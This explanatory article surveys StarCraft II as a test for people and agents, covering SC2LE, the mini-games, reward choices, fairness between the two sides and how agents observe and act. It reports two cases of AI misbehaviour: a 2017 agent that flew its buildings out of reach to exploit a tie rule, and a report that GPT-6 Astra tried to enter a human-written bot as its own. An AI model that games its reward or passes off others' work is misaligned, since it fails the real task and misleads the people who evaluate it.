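# StarCraft II as a shared test for people and reinforcement-learning agents

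## What StarCraft II is and why people and programs are tested on it

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy video game that Blizzard Entertainment released in July 2010. Two players each build a base, raise an army and try to destroy everything the other has built. "Real-time" means that both players act at once instead of taking turns. People play it for fun, on an official online ranking system, and for a living, and professionals were still competing for a world title in 2025. Since 2017, researchers have also trained programs on it through the StarCraft II Learning Environment (SC2LE), a set of tools from Blizzard and the AI laboratory DeepMind that lets a program observe the game and issue commands. Researchers can therefore have a person and a program play the same game and compare how well they do or how fast they learn. A fair comparison is hard to set up, mostly because of what the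 game demands of a human player.

### A game from start to finish

In the standard one-against-one match ("1v1"), each player first picks one of three races. The Terrans are humans, the Zerg are a swarm of assimilated alien species, and the Protoss are a technologically advanced people with psychic powers. Each race has its own units and buildings and requires different strategies to play as and to play against. Professionals tend to specialise in one race.

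Both players start with a small base and a few workers. Workers gather two resources, minerals and vespene gas, which the player spends on more workers, buildings and soldiers. Buildings must be built in a fixed order. A Terran player who wants marines, the basic infantry, must build a Supply Depot and then a Barracks before training any. More advanced buildings unlock stronger units. A player who loses every building loses the game. Games last from a few minutes to an hour. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues put a typical game at about ten minutes in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the paper on DeepMind's agent AlphaStar.

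In StarCraft II, a worker and a marine each cost fifty minerals, and much of the strategy is deciding which to buy. A worker brings in more minerals for the rest of the game, while a marine can fight now. A player who buys only workers dies to an early attack, and a player who buys only marines needs to win quickly because the opponent's economy will soon be larger. Players call managing the economy *macro* and controlling individual units in battle *micro*. Pulling a wounded marine out of the front line so that a healthy one takes the next shot is an example of micro. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the post that announced the agent, presents winning as a careful balance of the two. This balance is hard because a player who is controlling marines in a fight isn't spending the minerals that pile up at home.

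Players also can't see enemy units outside the sight of their own, a restriction called *fog of war*. To find out what the opponent is building, they must send a unit to look, which players call scouting. Scouting is usually worthwhile because, as DeepMind points out, StarCraft is like rock-paper-scissors in having no single best strategy, so the right choice depends on what the opponent is doing.

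The player also has to control the *camera*. The screen shows one part of the map in detail, and a small overview, the minimap, gives a coarse picture of the rest. To follow a fight somewhere else, or to go home and place a building, the player has to move the camera there. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), who introduced SC2LE in the paper *StarCraft II*, found that moving the camera was the most common action in 800,000 recorded games played by people, at 43% of the total.

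Four more terms come up constantly:

- The *ladder* is Blizzard's official online ranking system, which pairs players of similar strength.
- *MMR*, or Match Making Rating, is the ladder's estimate of a player's strength, much like an Elo rating in chess.
- *Grandmaster* is the highest of the ladder's seven leagues and holds the 200 or so best players of a region.
- *APM*, actions per minute, counts the commands a player issues: typically 30 to 300, rising roughly with skill, and professionals often spike above 500.

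### How a program learns to play

An *agent* is a program that observes the game and chooses actions. The agents in these comparisons mostly learn by *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. At each step the agent receives an observation, and its *policy* (in practice a neural network) turns that observation into a probability for every possible action. The agent draws an action from those probabilities, the game moves on, and a reward comes back. Training then adjusts the network so that actions with better results than expected become more probable. The quantity to increase is the *return*,

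$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1},$$

which adds up all rewards $r$ that arrive after step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward according to how far off it lies.

The reward that directly reflects the result of a StarCraft II game is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, given only when the game ends. This delay makes learning hard. An agent that acts three times a second makes 1,800 decisions in a ten-minute game. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 per decision, a win at the end is worth $0.99^{1800}$, or about 0.000000014, at the first decision, so a strong opening gets almost no credit for the victory it produced. AlphaStar's developers used no discount because the goal was to win. They also didn't start from random play. Their network first learned to imitate recorded human games (*replays*) and then improved by playing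 other agents.

### Why give both the same task

Ranking people against people and programs against programs doesn't show how the two groups compare. To find that out, people have to play against the programs. Programs for the original 1998 StarCraft had competed in yearly tournaments since 2009, yet in 2017 the SC2LE paper reported that amateurs could still beat the best of them.

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, report that a surprising number of tests that claim to measure human-like performance include no human data. They took 30 questions from each of nine well-known AI benchmarks and put them to 117 people. On average, the answers agreed with the official key only 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, agreement was 45%, which is worse than a coin flip. A program that scored 70% across the nine would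 match people, but it would look thirty points worse if one assumed that people score 100%. The parallel with StarCraft II is loose, because those questions were judgement calls about irony and morals, while the game has an undisputed winner. But a program's score on a practice scenario in the game still can't show how the program compares with people until people have played the same scenario.

A fair comparison between people and programs needs more than one person, and both sides need to take the same test. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance in human and machine* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) describes an image-recognition study that announced better-than-human performance based on a single human annotator. The paper's recommendations include matched trials, in which people and algorithms get the same items at the same difficulty. In StarCraft II this means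 the same map, opponent and time limit, so that a gap in scores can't come from one side having an easier game.

*AI GameStore* (2026) proposes to test machines on representative samples of all the games that people could invent and enjoy, against a typical human player allowed the same amount of play. StarCraft II would be only one of those games, so a fair match at it shows only who is better at StarCraft II. This limit matters because, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, artificial intelligence has almost always been narrow, meaning that it works in a single domain.

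Giving people and programs identical tasks can produce misleading comparisons. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes what a creature knows from what it can show under the conditions of a test. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that objects fall, but when psychologists showed them objects floating in mid-air, they stared longer at those objects. They knew about falling, but their clumsiness had hidden it, so treating them the same as adults would have produced the wrong answer. Similarly, a program that fails at StarCraft II through a screen built for human eyes may still have grasped the strategy, and a person who loses to a program may have had the better plan but slower fingers. A fair comparison therefore requires deciding which differences between the players to test and which ones interfere with the test.

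Ying and colleagues distinguish *human-level* performance, where the machine does as well as people, from *human-like* performance, where it also makes the same kinds of mistakes. Win rates measure only the first, because two players can win equally often while one loses to surprise early attacks and the other to being slowly starved of resources.

### Why use a game that people already play

Researchers could have written their own test. The SC2LE paper gives six reasons for using computer games instead:

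1. Success has a clear, objective measure.
2. Games put out rich streams of data, which suit neural networks.
3. Somebody outside the research made the game difficult and interesting for people.
4. A game runs anywhere with the same interface and the same dynamics, so other laboratories can take up exactly the same challenge.
5. Some games have a pool of keen human players, which allows comparison with very skilled ones.
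6. A game is a simulation, so researchers can control it precisely and run it at scale.

Having a test designed by outsiders matters most when comparing programs with people. A researcher who invents a test knows what the program is good at, and the test will drift toward that even if the researcher doesn't intend to cheat. Blizzard designed StarCraft II to be hard and fun for paying customers, not for the convenience of neural networks, and had been selling it for seven years before SC2LE existed.

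This protection applies only to the full 1v1 game. SC2LE also includes *mini-games*, short scenarios on small maps, which the researchers built themselves with their own scoring. The AlphaStar paper notes that the game's designers had human limits on reaction time and action rate in mind, and that removing them "changes the nature of the game". Some of the difficulty in StarCraft II is strategic, and some comes from having to perform 300 actions a minute with a mouse and keyboard. Software has almost no trouble with the second kind, so a game whose difficulty suits people may be very hard for a program in some places and trivial in others.

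The other five advantages hold for StarCraft II to varying degrees. The measure of success is clear for a whole game, where a player either has buildings left or doesn't. The game's running score of resources, units and buildings is a weaker measure, because it correlates only "to some extent" with winning. The data are rich, but in 2017 a program received them as *feature layers*, grids of numbers that each show one property of the scene, instead of the picture a person sees.

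Blizzard keeps changing StarCraft II, so the test is not always the same. AlphaStar learned from replays of versions 4.8.2 to 4.8.6 and then played human opponents on 4.9.3. Blizzard also changed the set of ladder maps a few weeks before that test, so AlphaStar played only on the four maps, out of seven, that were in both the old and new sets. A score is hard to reproduce without the version number and map list.

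StarCraft II's great strength as a test is a pool of players that hardly any laboratory could recruit. When AlphaStar played on the European ladder, about 90,000 people there were active enough to have a league place, ranging from casual players to professionals.

Programs can play many games of StarCraft II at once and faster than real time, while a person plays one game at a time at normal speed. A single thread runs a full ladder map at 200 to 700 game steps per second, roughly 9 to 31 times the 22.4 steps per second of an ordinary fast game, and researchers can run thousands of copies in parallel.

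### Seven ways a contest can be unfair

Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, reviewed three decades of matches between people and machines, from backgammon to the video game Dota 2, and sorted the complaints about fairness into seven kinds. Drawing on sport, they call a contest unfair if circumstances that should not affect the game substantially favour one side. Weightlifting can fairly reward strength, for example, but a chess game would be unfair if the better weightlifter started with better pieces.

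*Input* fairness concerns what each side perceives. When AlphaStar beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz in December 2018, it received the properties of every visible unit on the map at once, while MaNa had to move a camera around the map.

*Output* fairness concerns what each side can do, and how fast and precisely. SC2LE offers a *raw interface*, which lets a program command a unit directly by its identifier. To pull one wounded marine out of a group of forty, the program sends the marine's identifier and a destination, while a person has to spot the right marine in a moving crowd, click on it without hitting its neighbour, and then click on the ground behind the group.

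After 14 days of training, each of the agents from which DeepMind picked MaNa's opponents had up to 200 years of playing experience, measured in real-time StarCraft.

*Knowledge* means what others have worked out and written down. The later version of AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level in 2019, began by learning from 971,000 replays from players in the top 22% of the ladder. People also study replays and published openings, though no person gets through 971,000 games. Knowledge of the particular opponent also counts. When AlphaStar played on the ladder, its developers withheld its opponents' identities from the program and had it play under an anonymous account.

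Another point of comparison is compute. The same system had twelve agents in training, each on 32 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days, for a total of 384 chips and about 46 chip-years. It is unclear what the equivalent figure for a person would be. Canaan and colleagues consider using watts, but note that it is hard to separate the energy a brain spends on the game from the energy it spends on everything else.

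*Psychological* fairness covers fear, fatigue and nerves. After losing 5–0, MaNa remarked on "how much my gameplay relies on forcing mistakes". That kind of pressure wins games by rattling a human opponent, which doesn't work on a program.

People tend to have the advantage only in common sense. A newcomer who reads the word "Barracks" guesses that the building produces soldiers, while an agent trained from scratch gets the building type as a category in a grid of numbers and has to learn by trial and error what the building is for.

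These are matters of degree, and it is hard to decide which of them should count. Between human players the custom is fairly settled. Sport regulates input and output, with weight classes and bans on certain substances, and treats the rest as skill, so we praise a player for knowing more openings or keeping calm. When the opponent is a machine, people abandon this custom and complain about advantages they would admire in each other.

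Critics said that AlphaStar won at StarCraft II by controlling many units at once with inhuman efficiency. The writer Haomiao Huang replied that this was a good thing, since the research aims to develop techniques for real problems and a system ought to use its strengths. Speed should count when judging how useful the system is, but it distorts a comparison of who makes better decisions. AlphaStar's developers acknowledge that no notion of fairness in real-time matches is universally accepted, and they set their match conditions by consulting professional players and Blizzard staff. Canaan and colleagues argue that a completely fair comparison is impossible.

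### One game file, two tasks

A person and a program that play the same version of StarCraft II, on the same map and against the same opponent, may still have different tasks. In reinforcement learning, a task consists of what the player observes, which actions are available, how the world responds to them, and what counts as success. The game file fixes how the world responds and what counts as success. The observations and available actions depend on the interface between the player and the game, which for a person is a screen, a mouse and a keyboard.

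When an enemy attacks two bases at the same time, a human player sees the attacks on the minimap, jumps to one base, gives some orders, then jumps to the other, and loses a few units at the second base. Deciding where to look is much of the problem. A program using the raw interface gets the health of every unit at both bases in one list, so it still has to decide how to fight, but not where to look.

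The number of possible actions also depends on how the player controls the game, even though the rules stay the same. The SC2LE paper estimates about $10^8$ possible actions at a time for a player who points and clicks on a screen. AlphaStar could address any subset of its units directly, and its developers estimated about $10^{26}$.

Showing people and programs the same screen would narrow the gap but not close it. Firestone notes that human vision is sharp and coloured at the centre but blurry and nearly colour-blind at the edge, while a machine may process a whole image at one resolution, so the two can take in different information from the same photograph. In StarCraft II, a player staring at a battle in the middle of the screen can miss a unit sneaking past in the corner.

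The interface also affects performance. In tests against the same built-in computer opponent, AlphaStar did worse with a camera-like view than without one.

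## Choosing the task

The StarCraft II software can run anything from a two-minute exercise with one marine to a full match against a professional. A program may do well at one and fail completely at the other, so the result depends heavily on the choice of task. In 2015 Uriarte and Ontañón pointed out in *A Benchmark for StarCraft Intelligent Agents* that groups studying the older StarCraft often used their own testing methods, each built around particular aspects of play, which made progress hard to judge. Researchers who use SC2LE share the same software but still have to choose the task.

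### What SC2LE supplies

The ordinary Windows and Mac versions of StarCraft II contain an application programming interface (API) that lets other software start a game, read its state, issue commands and step through replays. For Linux, which most research clusters use, Blizzard made a reduced build that runs without a display. DeepMind contributed PySC2, a Python layer on top of the API that defines what an agent observes and which actions it can choose. PySC2 also includes the mini-games, a viewer that draws what the agent receives, and a few simple example agents, one of which acts at random.

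The game is mostly deterministic. According to Vinyals and colleagues, the two main sources of chance are small variations in weapon speed and the order in which the game updates its units. Researchers can remove or reduce both by fixing the random seed, so a person and an agent can start from practically the same situation.

SC2LE also came with replays. Vinyals and colleagues didn't filter their 800,000 games by skill, so the players ranged from casual to professional, and fewer than one game in a hundred came from the top players. Researchers can train agents on these games and also use them to check how people normally play before designing a test.

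The game's map editor matters most for choosing a task. A single map file can hold the terrain, the starting units, the actions a player may use, the scoring rule and the time limit, so sharing the file shares the whole task. Vinyals and colleagues urge researchers to define new tasks in map files rather than in the agent's code. If one laboratory writes a scouting bonus into its training program, another that loads the same map gets a different task without knowing it.

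### The seven mini-games

Each of SC2LE's seven mini-games tests a few actions or rules in isolation. The time limits below come from *Community mini-games for pySC2 Starcraft II Learning Environment*, a collection of extra maps by other users.

- *MoveToBeacon* (120 seconds). The player has one marine and gets a point each time it reaches a marked spot. The best plan is obvious, so the game tests only whether the player can send a unit to the right place quickly.
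- *CollectMineralShards* (120 seconds). Two marines pick up mineral shards scattered over the map, and more efficient movement gives a higher score. It tests control of two units at once, because sending both along the same path wastes one of them.
- *FindAndDefeatZerglings* (180 seconds). Three marines hunt for single Zerglings, small and fast Zerg fighters. The player has to move the camera and explore without covering the same ground twice.
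- *DefeatRoaches* (120 seconds). Nine marines fight four Roaches, which are tougher Zerg units. Each dead Roach gives 10 points and each dead marine costs 1. Whenever the player kills all four, five more marines and four new Roaches arrive. The skill is micro.
- *DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings* (120 seconds). The rules are the same, but the enemies are Zerglings and Banelings, worth 5 points each. Banelings explode and hurt everything nearby, so marines that stand close together die together. The player has to adapt to what the enemy can do.
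- *CollectMineralsAndGas* (420 seconds). The player starts with a small base, and the score is the total amount of resources gathered. A good player spends early income on more workers and a second base, so the game tests investment.
- *BuildMarines* (900 seconds). The player again starts with a small base and scores by training marines, which takes workers, Supply Depots and Barracks in the right order. It tests planning over a longer stretch.

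The scoring rules can be more complicated than they look. In *DefeatRoaches*, a player who kills the first four Roaches and loses five marines scores 4 × 10 − 5 = 35 and enters the next fight with nine marines (four survivors and five reinforcements). A player who loses only two marines scores 38, only three points more, but has twelve marines for the next fight. Most of the reward for careful play comes in later fights. An agent discovers this through millions of attempts, but a person with half an hour needs to be told the scoring rule beforehand.

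Vinyals and colleagues considered *BuildMarines* the most strategically demanding of the seven mini-games and perhaps the closest to the full game. Its map allows only the few actions needed to build marines, and they note that an agent would find the task much harder without this restriction. The restriction helps the agent more than it helps a person, because an agent that starts by acting at random would otherwise have to try every irrelevant action, while a person would spend little time on them.

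### Two rewards for the full game

Researchers who choose the full game also have to choose the reward. The win/tie/loss reward at the end of the game encourages an agent only to win, or to tie if it can't win.

The alternative is the *Blizzard score*, which players see on the victory screen and which SC2LE reports at every step. It adds up the player's current resources, researched upgrades, and units and buildings that are alive or under construction. The agent's reward is the change in this score. Mining 50 minerals raises it by 50. Spending them on a marine leaves it unchanged, because the marine is also worth 50. Losing the marine lowers the score by 50, even if it first killed an enemy worth 100, since the score covers only the player's own side. A trade that helps win the game can therefore earn a negative reward. The score rewards gathering resources and keeping what the player has,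 but it doesn't directly reward attacking.

In 2017 Vinyals and colleagues trained agents on each reward. The agents played Terran against the game's easiest built-in computer opponent on a map from the ranked ladder, and a game that reached 30 minutes counted as a tie. The researchers tried three network designs with 100 different training settings each and ran every combination for 600 million agent steps, but none of the agents learned to win a single game.

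Under the win/tie/loss reward, the most successful agent used the Terrans' ability to fly their buildings, moving them out of range of the enemy's attacks. The weak opponent then struggled to destroy the last of them within 30 minutes, so the agent often got 0 for a tie instead of −1 for a loss. This raised its reward, but any player would consider the strategy useless. The behaviour depended on the tie rule, which the researchers had added to keep games short.

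Agents that trained on the Blizzard score mostly left their starting workers mining and built nothing. This is probably because an agent acts almost at random early in training, and a random order usually pulls a worker away from the minerals, which cuts income immediately. Building more workers would have raised income later, but only after the agent gave several correct orders in a row. The same thing happened in *CollectMineralsAndGas*, where only the best agent learned to build extra workers and send them mining.

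The agents that failed in these ways were trained from scratch. Agents that start from human replays, as AlphaStar did, can do better even on modest hardware. In *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents*, Opanowicz (2021) used about 18,000 replays on one map and about ten days on a PC with one graphics card to train an agent that won a fair share of its games against the built-in AI.

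### Four kinds of task

Mini-games give the most information per minute of the possible tasks. A person can play all seven once in about half an hour, and each attempt produces a numerical score instead of only a win or loss. They also take little compute to run for agents. *CollectMineralShards* runs at 1,600 to 2,000 game steps per second on one processor thread, several times faster than a full ladder map. Every laboratory can load the same map files and compare its scores with those accumulated since 2017.

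The weakness of mini-games is their low ceiling. Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) say in *Two-Bridge* that simple agents already reach the top of what the mini-games can measure. In *MoveToBeacon*, a novice averaged 26 points and a grandmaster 28, so an agent that scores 27 could resemble either. Before using a mini-game, a researcher should check that beginners and experts get clearly different scores on it.

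#### The full game against the built-in AI

The built-in AI is a set of hand-written rules with ten levels of difficulty. It is always available, runs fast, and plays the same way for everyone. Levels 8 to 10 cheat by getting extra resources or seeing through the fog of war. According to Opanowicz, an inexperienced player can beat the easiest level, while beating the middle level usually takes several hours of practice with strategy games. Some players put the strongest level that doesn't cheat in the Silver or Gold league, roughly the top 60 to 70% of regular players, so most regular players would beat it.

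Win rates against the built-in AI mostly measure whether a program can beat one fixed set of strategies, which Vinyals and colleagues warn are narrow and easy to exploit. A program that has found one attack that always works against the built-in AI will look strong, but a person will lose to that attack once or twice and then prepare for it.

Researchers who test language models have nevertheless made this their usual task. Their results are hard to compare, partly because papers name the difficulty levels differently. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists level 6 as "Harder" and level 7 as "VeryHard", while *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025) lists level 5 as "Harder" and level 6 as "Very Hard". Level 7 is the strongest opponent that doesn't cheat in both papers, so only the names differ, and studies should report the level number.

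The number of games matters more. If a program's true win rate is 50%, its result over $n$ games will typically fall within about $2\sqrt{0.25/n}$ of that, which is 22 percentage points for 20 games, 16 for 40 and 10 for 100. Shen and colleagues tested one version of their agent in 20 games at each level, with a single pairing of races. It won 70% against level 6 and 85% against level 7. Level 7 should be harder to beat, but the difference is only three games and could be chance. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) used 40 rounds against levels 5 and 6. In *Orak* (2025), a test of language models on many video games, two models each won all four of their StarCraft II matches, which a program with a true win rate of 50% would do one time in sixteen.

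The player's task can also change while the opponent stays the same. *Orak* pauses the game while the model thinks, which no human player can do. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* introduced TextStarCraft II, in which a model reads a text summary and makes only high-level decisions, which scripts carry out. With this help, GPT-3.5 won 50% of its games against level 6 and 8% against level 7. Shen and colleagues made their models give every order themselves, and a much smaller model, after further training on its own best games, won 85% and 95% against those levels. The second result is more impressive than the percentages suggest, but it is unclear how much more, because the two tasks differ in more than one way.

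#### The full game against people

The comparison depends on matches against people, and a program can't rely on fixed habits against them. The main difficulty is the human time required. Measuring a win rate to within 10 points takes 100 games, or almost 17 hours at ten minutes a game. Training is also demanding, and Panda and colleagues cite an estimate of more than a trillion game steps for AlphaStar, which they consider out of reach for most researchers.

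Laboratories can compare their results only if they use comparable opponents. The official ladder provides these, but a laboratory needs Blizzard's cooperation to enter a program. Without the ladder, one group may recruit students and another semi-professionals, so a 60% win rate will mean something different in each study. Enthusiasts run unofficial ladders, such as AI Arena, that rank programs consistently, but only against other programs.

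#### A new map made for the study

With the map editor, a researcher can build a task that neither people nor agents have practised and vary one thing at a time. Panda and colleagues did this because they found the full game too big and the mini-games too small. A cliff divides their map into two halves, connected only by two bridges. The player controls five marines and can win by reaching a beacon or by killing the enemy marines, but can't do both. There are three, five or eight enemies, and the starting positions put the beacon closer, the enemy closer or both equally far, which makes nine versions of the task. There is no economy and no fog of war.

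The researchers trained three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms for 10 million steps on each version, using one workstation. When the beacon and the enemy were equally far away, win rates stayed mostly below 60%, and most final attempts reached the five-minute limit. The agents rarely won by fighting, even with five marines against three. A win rate alone would not have shown this pattern, which the researchers found by recording four separate endings: a win by beacon, a win by combat, a defeat and a timeout.

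A task's designer decides how many points each outcome is worth. Reaching the beacon earned 25 points and killing the enemy earned 10, but both count as one win in the published win rate. A person told only to "win the round" has no reason to prefer the beacon, so a fair comparison would require telling people the points or making them equal for both outcomes.

The main drawback of a new map is that it has no earlier scores to compare results with. Someone has to collect human scores, and other laboratories have to adopt the map before results can be compared across studies. Two-Bridge was tested only with algorithms, so it is still unclear whether a person would find five marines against three easy.

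### Writing a player instead of being one

StarSkirmish still uses StarCraft, but the task is almost completely different. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) describes the October 2026 version, in which a language model doesn't play the game itself but has one hour to write a program, or bot, that does. The bot plays the Protoss race in StarCraft: Brood War, the expansion to the original 1998 game. The model starts from a skeleton bot that only mines, which is roughly the level the 2017 agents reached. It can read three demonstration bots, compile its code, run practice games and study the results, but it has no internet access. Whatever is in its folder when the hour ends is its entry.

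Nine models each wrote five bots. Each bot played 18 games against each of 13 opponents: ten competitive bots by human programmers and the three demonstration bots. That makes 234 games per bot and 1,170 per model. A model's score is its average win rate. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first, but it won 7% of its games, or about 19 of 270, against the three strongest human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain.

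The 7% is weak evidence that AI is still bad at StarCraft, because the model had an hour of programming, while people had much longer to write and improve the bots it was compared with. McPheeters grants that the hour is part of the explanation. A fair comparison with people would give human programmers the same hour, skeleton and practice opponents, and the best StarCraft players would have no special advantage in it.

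The results also suggest that the task mostly measures programming and the use of time. The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest bots. GPT-6 Astra started these games early, while its own bots were still losing them. Across the nine models, scores were only weakly related to a broad index of AI ability (a rank correlation of 0.26, where 1 would mean the same order), but they did follow results on olympiad programming problems. Lane (2026) reported in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft* that GPT-6 Astra tried to use a human-written bot as its own in an earlier live contest.

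Even small changes to a task can alter the ranking. In the September version of *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were practically tied for first place. Three weeks later, Astra was clearly ahead and Opus 5.5 shared third place with two other models. In between, McPheeters had replaced the software all the models shared with each company's own, raised the models' reasoning effort, and switched from ratings to plain win rates. Any of these changes could have caused Opus 5.5's drop.

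How a task scores unfinished games also matters. In StarSkirmish, if a game reaches 60 minutes, the side that has destroyed more units and buildings wins. A bot that flew its buildings out of reach and waited would lose under this rule, but would have tied in the 2017 experiments.

### Whether the software still runs

Researchers can still run SC2LE, but its makers have largely stopped developing it. As of November 2026, the newest release of DeepMind's *PySC2* was still version 4.0.0, with ready-made Linux packages for Python 3.8 to 3.10. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the last change to PySC2's code to July 2024. Blizzard last changed its C++ library for the API in December 2019, and volunteers now continue it as *cpp sc2*.

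The current game still includes the API on Windows and Mac. The experiments in *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* ran on version 5.0.14 in 2025, and Panda and colleagues used PySC2 in 2026. The Linux downloads listed by Ecosyste.ms, however, end at version 4.10, the next version after the one on which AlphaStar played human opponents in 2019, and the ladder map packs also end in 2019. The ready-made replay packs stop at version 3.16.1, though Blizzard's *The StarCraft II API Has Arrived* had led researchers to expect new ones after each update. Replays open only in the version that recorded them.

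DeepMind wrote that it had tested PySC2 thoroughly only on Linux, but Panda and colleagues now find Windows and Mac reliable and Linux less stable. This is inconvenient for large training runs, which usually happen on Linux machines.

The game version also affects scores. WhiRL, the laboratory that maintains *SMAC*, a set of small StarCraft II battles in which a separate agent controls each unit, warns that results from version 4.6.2 aren't always comparable with those from 4.10. SMAC dates from 2019, and Panda and colleagues report that many algorithms now win nearly every game in most of its scenarios. Its successor, SMACv2 (2023), adds more randomness and variety. LLM-PySC2 (2024) lets language models control units directly. SC2Arena, a task set by Shen and colleagues, covers all three races and lets agents play each other. Most of these sets compare only programs, so researchers who want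 human scores will usually have to collect them.

Version mismatches are a particular risk when people take part. Someone who installs StarCraft II today gets the current version, while an agent on a Linux cluster may be training on the 2019 version, which has different unit strengths and maps. Researchers can train the agent on Windows or Mac machines, which is slower, or have people play the old version on Linux through PySC2's own viewer, which DeepMind describes as "fairly simple and incomplete".

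## Giving both sides the same view and the same controls

Researchers have connected programs to StarCraft II through the rendered picture, feature layers, the raw interface, or text summaries written for language models. The choice determines how much an agent has to find out for itself and how much of each command other software carries out.

### Pixels and feature layers

Rendered images are the closest match to what a person sees. An agent that receives only images of the screen and minimap has to recognise a marine by its shape and judge its health from a small coloured bar. In 2017 the API didn't yet render pixels, but Vinyals and colleagues planned to add this so that researchers could compare agents with people more closely.

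*AVA* (2025) describes an environment that gives such images to vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input. The environment can also add a written description of each unit's exact health, shields and weapon cooldown (the time until it can fire again), since these may be unclear in the pictures. A person has to estimate the cooldown by watching the unit, so an agent with this description has more information than a player looking at the same picture.

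Language models can do very badly without a text description of the game. *Orak* includes the farming game Stardew Valley, where the 2024 model GPT-4o earned 81% of a human expert's profit when it read the state of the farm as text, and nothing when it had only screenshots. In the screenshots, watered soil looks only slightly darker than dry soil, and the date is in small print. Someone who saw only the screenshot score might wrongly conclude that the model couldn't plan a harvest.

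Feature layers keep the layout of the picture but replace its colours with numbers. Where a marine stands, one layer holds the code for "marine", another its 45 health points, and another the number of the player who owns it. PySC2 provides one set of layers for the part of the map the camera shows and a coarser set for the minimap. It also gives the agent the information a person reads around the edge of the screen, such as the minerals in stock and the units in production. The agent never has to learn what a marine looks like, but it still has to move the camera, and the fog of war still applies.

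A person sees a much sharper picture than this agent. On a monitor 1,920 pixels wide, one column of a 64-column layer is as wide as 30 pixels. People also hear the game, while PySC2 gives agents only the important notifications, as data.

The two views also cover slightly different ground. The ordinary game shows the map in perspective, so units near the top of the screen look smaller and the top edge takes in a wider strip of land than the bottom edge. PySC2 draws feature layers from a camera that points straight down, so every cell covers the same amount of ground. The agent therefore sees a little more than a person does at the bottom of the screen and a little less at the top. A person may spot an enemy scout in a top corner while an agent with its camera in the same place receives nothing about it. For the same reason, an agent that learns from human replays can't reproduce every click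 in them.

To check that the layers didn't badly handicap agents, Vinyals and colleagues played the game from the layers. This was clearly different from normal play, but at a resolution of 64 by 64 cells or more, a person could still select and control single small units such as Zerglings.

The check shows that the layers hold enough information for fine control, but not that people play equally well from them, because the paper gives no scores for people using the layers. A study could find out by having the same people play a mini-game both ways, and it would be worth reporting how an agent compares with both averages. If people averaged 25 points from the normal screen and 20 from the layers, an agent with 22 points would be better than people using the layers and worse than people using the normal screen.

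### One command from a keyboard and from PySC2

To send selected marines to a ramp after they finish their current order, a person presses M for "move", holds Shift to queue the order, and clicks on the ramp. A PySC2 agent does this with a single action, `move_screen(queued, screen)`, setting `queued` to yes and `screen` to the ramp's cell, say (40, 12). This is a *compound action* because it combines several key presses and clicks.

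Selecting the marines works similarly. A person drags the mouse from one corner of the group to the opposite corner. The agent calls `select_rect` with the two corners and a yes-or-no value for whether to add the units to the current selection. Both have to select units before giving them an order.

Every PySC2 action is a function with its arguments. There are about 300 functions and 13 types of argument, from yes-or-no values to points on the screen. Most of the possible actions come from the arguments. On a screen of 64 by 64 cells, `move_screen` takes a yes-or-no value and one point, which gives 2 × 4,096 = 8,192 versions. `select_rect` takes a yes-or-no value and two points, which gives 2 × 4,096 × 4,096, or about 34 million.

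At any moment most of the functions are unavailable. For example, a player who has selected nothing can't order a move. People can see the available actions on the *command card*, a panel of buttons on the screen. PySC2 gives the agent a list of the available functions and treats any other choice as an error.

Agents usually deal with this by *masking*, which sets the probability of every unavailable function to zero and scales up the others so they add up to one. If the network gives "train marine" 50%, "move" 30% and "attack" 20%, but the player hasn't selected a Barracks, masking raises "move" to 60% and "attack" to 40%. Masking matters most early in training. If 15 of 300 functions were available, an untrained agent choosing evenly among all 300 would make an error 95% of the time. The list of available functions doesn't cover their arguments, so an agent can still try to put a building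 where none fits.

Because of compound actions and masking, the agent doesn't have to learn some things that a human beginner does. Experienced players press M and Shift without thinking, so they are at little disadvantage, but a beginner may spend the first half hour looking for the right key. A study with beginners can reduce this gap by teaching the keys first or printing them on a card next to the keyboard.

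Vinyals and colleagues chose not to let agents command every unit separately, as earlier StarCraft environments had done. They argued that agents could learn more easily from human replays if their controls were similar to people's, that ordering each unit separately would require a superhuman number of actions, and that Blizzard had designed the game for the ordinary controls. But two years later, DeepMind used the raw interface for AlphaStar.

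### AlphaStar's list of units and its camera

At each step, AlphaStar received a list of up to 512 units and buildings, with their type, owner, health, position and other properties, and a map of 128 by 128 cells. To act, it chose a type of action, the units to carry it out, a target, whether to queue or repeat the order, and how long to wait before its next observation. It could send marines to a ramp in one action, without selecting them first.

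The version that played on the ladder in 2019 also had a camera, a rectangle of 32 by 20 game units that the agent had to move as one of its actions. For each enemy unit outside the rectangle, the list gave only its owner, its position and whether it was, for example, a building remembered in the fog. This is close to what a person gets from the minimap, except that AlphaStar still had a separate entry for each enemy. A person can hardly tell 12 attackers from 20 in a smear of red dots.

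Within the camera view, AlphaStar received some information that people have to infer or remember. Vinyals and colleagues list the armour upgrades of enemy units, attack cooldowns, and units hidden behind other units.

AlphaStar chose its targets on a single grid of 256 by 256 cells covering the whole map. If one cell covers one game unit, the camera view contains only 32 × 20 = 640 cells, so a person can click much more precisely than AlphaStar there. Outside the camera view, AlphaStar was more precise, because a person has to click on the small minimap. Some actions, such as placing a building, worked only inside the camera view.

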